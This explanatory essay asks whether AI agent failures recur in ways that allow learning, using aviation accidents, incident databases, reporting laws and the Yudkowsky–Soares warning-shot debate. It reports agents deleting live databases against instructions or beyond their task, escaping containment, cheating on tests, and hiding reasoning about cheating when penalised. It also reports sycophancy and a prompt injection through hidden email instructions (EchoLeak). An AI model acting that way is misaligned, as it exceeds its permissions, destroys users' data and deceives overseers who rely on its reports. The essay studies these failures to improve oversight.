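Bonta's lawsuit, filed on 16 November, asks the court to order changes in how OpenAI tests its models, which could bind the company without a new statute. It relies on the state's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, an old legal ground for stopping conduct that endangers the public. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

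## Whether AI failures will recur similarly enough to learn from

In 2025 and 2026 AI agents broke into outside systems, deleted companies' data and cheated on tests, and each kind of failure now has several examples. Engineers and officials can learn from such failures, as aviation did from its accidents, if five conditions hold:

- Smaller failures happen before one that nobody can reverse.
- The mechanism behind them persists long enough for a lesson to be useful.
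- Investigators can find the cause.
- People record the events in ways that others can compare.
- Someone can impose the remedy.

Aviation meets these conditions fairly well. The industry can still change after even the worst crash, airliners stay in service for decades, flight recorders usually show what happened, one board investigates, and the FAA can ground a fleet. There are serious arguments for and against AI meeting each condition.

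### Short-lived models and longer-lived failures

Developers often replace their leading models within months. Suppose investigators need three similar incidents to find a cause, and one happens every two months after a model's release. They will find the cause after six months, and by then the developer may have withdrawn the model. In general, if investigators need n incidents and one happens every T months, they will find the cause after n × T months. What they learn can protect users of that model only if it stays in use for longer than that.

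Real incidents would come at irregular intervals. If they happen at random at the same average rate, the Poisson formula from the 737 MAX calculation gives the chance of a third incident before the model is retired.

| Model's time in use | Incidents expected | Chance of at least three |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 | 32% |
| 6 months | 3 | 58% |
| 12 months | 6 | 94% |

These figures treat each model separately. If agents from five companies failed in the same way, each at that rate, and the companies pooled their reports, the third incident would come after about five weeks on average. Heavier use would also shorten the interval.

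The calculation also assumes that the mechanism disappears with the model, and coding agents give some reason to doubt that. In July 2025 an agent made by Replit, a software company, reportedly deleted a customer's live database. That same month, Google's Gemini CLI reportedly deleted a user's files. In April 2026 an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. The AI Incident Database's *LLM-integrated code assistants* page lists a later case in which an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reportedly deleted most of a startup founder's files. The database also includes a developer's claim that Google's Gemini assistant removed nearly 30,000 lines of working code in 2026.

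Models from at least three developers therefore seem to have failed in similar ways in little more than a year. If so, the cause is probably something they share, such as permission to delete live data without anyone confirming the command. People grant that permission when they connect a model to their tools, and it can stay in place through any number of upgrades. On this view, replacing models often even helps investigators, because the model changes while the rest of the setup stays the same.

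Similar AI failures can have different causes. Replit's agent reportedly made changes despite repeated instructions not to, while the PocketOS agent seems to have misunderstood a routine task. Retraining can also remove one habit and strengthen another. For example, the newest chatbots rarely invent academic references but approve of users' preferences more readily than earlier ones did. Lessons about what permissions to give AI agents will probably stay useful longer than lessons about a particular model's habits.

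### Diagnosing a failure or training it away

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to halt the development of more advanced AI, doubt that developers learn much from failures. In *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare AI developers with NASA after the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts in a launch rehearsal in 1967. Engineers traced the fire to a probable combination of a silver-plated wire with worn insulation, a leaky cooling line near it, and a cabin full of pure oxygen and flammable material. They understood every component, so they could change what had failed. NASA later sent seven Apollo craft to land on the moon, and six did.

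Yudkowsky and Soares write that when an AI system does something nobody asked for, the developer retrains it until the behaviour is rare. Nobody can trace the behaviour to a specific fault, they argue, because AI systems are "grown and not crafted". If they are right, developers would learn little more from a hundred failures than from one, because they could not diagnose the cause.

Their example is sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree with users. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes the same problem. OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model on 25 April 2025, and the model became much too agreeable. The company said that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause this. That hypothesis falls well short of NASA's account of the fire. Sycophancy was still a problem that August, so this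 case supports Yudkowsky and Soares.

One response is to analyze incidents by their causes. Ezell and colleagues adapt methods that aviation investigators use to trace an accident from a company's practices down to one person's mistake. They look for three kinds of cause. System factors come from how the developer built the agent, including its training data and the code that links the model to its tools. Contextual factors come from the task and surroundings, such as a web page with hidden instructions. Cognitive errors are faults in what the agent observed, understood, decided or did, though the term does not imply a humanlike mind. This sorting helps because different people can fix different causes. If hidden text on a website makes an agent leak private data, the developer can filter what the agent reads, and the user's employer can block the site.

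They apply the method to EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential information. The public record shows that Microsoft's filters missed the instructions, but not whether the model mistook them for the user's request or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. Finding out would take logs of what the model read and generated, along with records of how Microsoft changed its defences, so at least part of the uncertainty came from a lack of access to records.

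Crash investigators do not always find the full cause of an accident either. The Civil Aeronautics Board never determined why the pilots who collided over the Grand Canyon failed to see each other, but regulators did not need to know this to make air traffic control compulsory at high altitude. Similarly, requiring a person to approve every deletion would protect a database even if no one knew why a model had tried to delete data.

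Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour by its internal workings. Ezell and colleagues suggest that investigators with enough access could rerun an incident on the same version of the model and examine which internal concepts drove its actions. They present this as something investigators may need, not as established practice. Air crash investigators cannot do the same with a crew. Developers can also use interpretability findings to edit a model directly, but this can make it worse at other things.

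The evidence can also mislead investigators or disappear. A model's reasoning text does not always reflect what produced its answer. Ezell and colleagues cite experiments in which developers penalised models for reasoning openly about cheating, and the models learned to hide it. Retraining can therefore remove evidence of a fault without fixing it. Logs may also be deleted before a similar incident occurs. In 2025 Anthropic kept users' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. If incidents happened every two months, the log of the first would usually be gone before the second, unless somebody had flagged it.

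Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is stronger for tendencies that training puts into the model, while incident analysis works better for faults in the systems around it. The 2026 intrusions involved both kinds of problem. After OpenAI closed the routes its agents had used in the summer, another agent escaped in September.

### Databases of AI incidents

Sean McGregor, a machine-learning researcher, started the AI Incident Database because companies were repeating one another's mistakes. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) names two models for it, aviation's shared accident records and the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which gives each publicly known software flaw a number for everyone to cite. In McGregor's hypothetical example, a manager designing video recommendations for children searches the database, learns that YouTube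 Kids suggested inappropriate videos, and writes safeguards into the plan. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a later study of AI harms, also names aviation as the inspiration.

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and editors group reports of the same event under one number. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) found 874 incidents in the database in January 2025, and the database's numbering passed 1,700 in 2026. Its *AI agent systems* page lists the larger intrusions of 2026 as separate entries.

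The database files both Boeing 737 MAX crashes as incident number 3. This keeps the reports together but hides the repetition that finally persuaded the FAA to act. The database has since added a category for repeats. According to *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025), a "variant" shares its causes, harms and type of system with an incident already on file, and the editors list it under the original. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists whether repeats are one incident or many as an unsolved question. To help people learn from recurrence, a database needs to link repeats and count each one.

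Most entries rely on press reports, which seldom include logs or details of the system. Ezell and colleagues relay an example of two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle, one linked to unexpected braking and the other to a misread stop sign. A coarse classification could record both as collisions with the same technical cause. Like NASA's reports, the entries lack figures on use, so researchers cannot calculate accident rates from them. In *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, McGregor told Bloomberg Government's Basu that customers trust aviation more because the government knows "on a per mile basis how safe it is to fly".

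### Two deleted databases compared

The Replit and PocketOS entries in the AI Incident Database, *Incident 1152* and *Incident 1469*, show how well the records support comparison. The table's fields come from these entries.

| Field | Replit | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 18 July 2025 | 24 April 2026 |
| Product | Replit's coding agent | Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Event | Deleted a live database during a freeze on changes | Deleted a live database and backups while working on a test system |
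| Main cause | AI | AI |
| Intent | Unintentional | Unintentional |
| Stage | After deployment | After deployment |
| Risk category | Lack of capability or robustness | Lack of capability or robustness |

Software assigned the last four codes, and they match exactly. But the same codes would fit a driverless car that missed a red light, so the match is weak evidence that the incidents are alike. The products differ, so the second event does not count as a variant of the first. The written descriptions show the useful similarity, which is that both agents destroyed live data with no attacker involved. The site's automatic list of similar incidents misses this, and for PocketOS it suggests a security robot that drove into a fountain, a badly balanced video game and the theft of cryptocurrency from a fund in 2016. A human editor made a closer match by linking Replit to the Gemini CLI deletion.

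The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that also covers both events, in *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) and *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The AI-generated summaries describe the same basic failure. The PocketOS summary also shows why one source is not enough. It reports significant data loss, while the AI Incident Database adds that Railway, which hosted the data, helped recover it.

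In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (September 2026) describe a catalogue of incidents involving AI agents. Each record has a permanent number, a source and a verbatim quotation. Its fields cover how independently the agent acted, what triggered the event, which safeguards existed, how the public learned of it and whether anyone suffered real harm. They code the Replit deletion (AIR-2025-0061) as real harm by a "semi-autonomous" agent, because the agent issued several consequential commands without approval for each. They code EchoLeak (AIR-2025-0039) as a demonstrated capability, because nobody documented harm to a customer, and the agent as an "assistant", because it was answering a user at the time. These fields distinguish two events that a general list might count as equals. They would also group Replit and PocketOS together, because they do not depend on who made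 the product.

Kumar and colleagues found 602 candidate events in 17 kinds of source and merged duplicates to reach 487 records. The share that involved real harm depended mostly on how the event became public:

| How the event became public | Records | Real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability that researchers or vendors disclosed | 199 | 2 |
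| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

An overall harm rate would therefore mostly reflect how many security researchers publish. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, 24 per cent involved real harm, but the share rises to 40 per cent without the ten websites that supplied the most records. It was 54 per cent for fully autonomous agents and 8 per cent for assistants. This gap does not show that autonomy causes harm, because many of the assistant records are vulnerability reports.

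The most useful finding is the 92 failures that involved no attacker. Kumar and colleagues compared the registry with InjecAgent, a published test for agents, and found that all 1,054 of InjecAgent's cases involved an attacker's hidden instruction. A company that relied on such tests would never check for failures like the one that hit Replit's customer. As McGregor wanted, the record of past incidents shows developers a danger that their own tests leave out.

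The registry has large gaps. In 390 of the 487 records, sources did not say whether safeguards held, and the agent's access to tools is listed as unknown in all 487. An investigator would most want to compare that detail with the PocketOS case, where the agent used an access token with very broad powers. A second reviewer checked all the labels but could see the first reviewer's choices. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their employer sells security products for agents. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026), the registry's website, warns that its counts reflect "who publishes, not who gets attacked".

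*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list by METR, which evaluates AI systems, has the same bias. It describes 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against users' intentions. Of the 24 from public sources, 21 came from Anthropic's own reports on its models. Anthropic may simply disclose more than other companies, and if critics punish it for that, the others will learn to disclose less.

### What developers have to report

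The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The reporting deadlines are two days for infrastructure disruption, ten for a death and 15 for the rest, according to Sidhu and colleagues. They apply to systems the Act calls high-risk, such as some hiring software. The EU has postponed its high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review (July 2026), so the deadlines will probably have little effect before then. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents.

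California's frontier AI transparency law, SB 53, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most kinds of incident must be reported only if they cause actual harm. A model deceiving its developers is an exception, but only if the deception occurs outside a test meant to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition of a reportable incident and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq (April 2026). An earlier version of the act would have required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

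Neither deletion would qualify in California, because nobody was hurt. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system that collects AI near misses the way NASA's reporting system does for aviation. Companies' automatic monitoring is only a partial substitute. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38 per cent of incidents.

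The laws also judge incidents one at a time. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with EU financial rules, which make firms add together related technology incidents with the same root cause. The paper proposes eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs international attention and tests them on ten cases. One case is psychological harm from chatbots, for which it cites OpenAI's estimate that about 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. No single conversation would have passed the threshold, but together they did.

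When harm is continuous, grouping incidents would set off an alarm that never stops. Gomez and colleagues propose watching for abnormal changes, as banks do by checking whether fraud losses exceed a set tolerance. That would suit harms with no clear beginning or end, but it requires usage data that only companies have.

### Who can impose a remedy

A developer that runs its model on its own servers can change it for every user at once, whereas airlines had to repair aircraft one at a time. Companies whose services a model uses can also make changes. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway improved its safeguards, which should protect its customers from other agents too. The European Commission has stronger powers than any American regulator, since it can require a company to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model.

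But a developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, cannot recall the copies. Other hosting companies do not have to adopt Railway's repair, and no American agency can order all of them to require confirmation before an AI agent deletes a database. The railroad studies suggest that the lack of such an agency matters, because railroads learned from one another's accidents mainly through an agency's recommendations and rules.

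Responsibility is also hard to assign. PocketOS depended on Cursor, Anthropic and Railway, and its founder blamed "systemic failures" among its suppliers. *For the General Counsel*, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's note on three agent incidents that companies disclosed in 2026, observes that parties with different interests each hold part of the record. Companies may still have a reason to want an outside authority. McGregor argued that without good government statistics, people will blame even the most responsible company for harm that the least responsible one causes.

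### Warning shots and failures that nobody can reverse

The remaining condition is that smaller failures come first. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, to win any conflict with humanity before anyone could respond. Any AI disaster that people survive would therefore come from a weaker system, and they fear people would draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, developers might say the danger was AI in the wrong hands and that they had to hurry to build defences. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, developers might say the model needed to be clever enough to notice the trick. Either response would speed up the work that Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop.

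They also doubt that danger grows in proportion to ability on the way to superintelligence, so there may be no unmistakable warning while systems are still weak enough to be safe. People may get used to milder signs, so that each escape attempt seems less newsworthy than the last. PC Gamer's headline on the PocketOS story, nine months after Replit's, began "Here we go again".

Yudkowsky and Soares think even a huge shock may not be enough to bring reform. In their view, the mere possibility that COVID-19 came from a laboratory should have led governments to ban experiments that make viruses more dangerous, even though scientists still dispute the virus's origin. In August 2025 such experiments were continuing with few restrictions, although Yudkowsky and Soares noted that the United States seemed inclined to stop funding them.

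The opposing view is that governments can build up effective rules without one unmistakable warning, from events that each justify only a modest rule. An intrusion can lead to a reporting duty, the reports can show where outside evaluators are needed, and the evaluators can find weaknesses that justify a power to stop a training run. Each step leaves behind people, records and legal powers that make the next easier, as the temporary airways board of 1957 made it easier to set up the FAA. These measures can be useful against more capable systems even if they don't mention superintelligence. Better monitoring and stronger isolation matter more as agents improve, at least until agents can defeat them.

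METR's evidence gives this view some support. None of the agents on its list had taken effective steps to disable monitoring or erase their logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. METR also judged that the agents were far from able to keep copies of themselves running if people made a determined effort to shut them down. But METR drew most of the cases from what companies chose to publish, and it cannot rule out more severe ones. Having a monitor was also not enough in the later Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI's alarm came too late.

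Writing before the 2026 intrusions, Yudkowsky and Soares called the response to earlier warnings a "collective shrug". Pauses and bills followed the intrusions, so that description is no longer quite fair, but the response remains far smaller than they think necessary.

The two views differ most on whether a catastrophic failure would happen in the same way as the small ones. If a much more capable agent did harm by pushing past its limits to finish a task, as OpenAI's agents did, then today's lessons would carry over. If it could tell when people were watching and waited to do harm until they could not stop it, incidents might become rarer as the danger grew, and the decline would look like success. The experiments in which models learned to hide their reasoning about cheating are small-scale evidence that this possibility should be taken seriously. Outside evaluators would need to check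 why incidents had declined before anyone treated the decline as progress.

A gradual approach may also be too slow. Two years passed between the Grand Canyon collision and the Federal Aviation Act, and in two years developers may release several generations of models. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that a minor disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence, but they think officials would already have to want the ban. They cite the invasion of Iraq, which some American officials had favoured before September 11. The attacks gave those officials an opportunity to pursue it, although Iraq was largely unrelated to the attacks.
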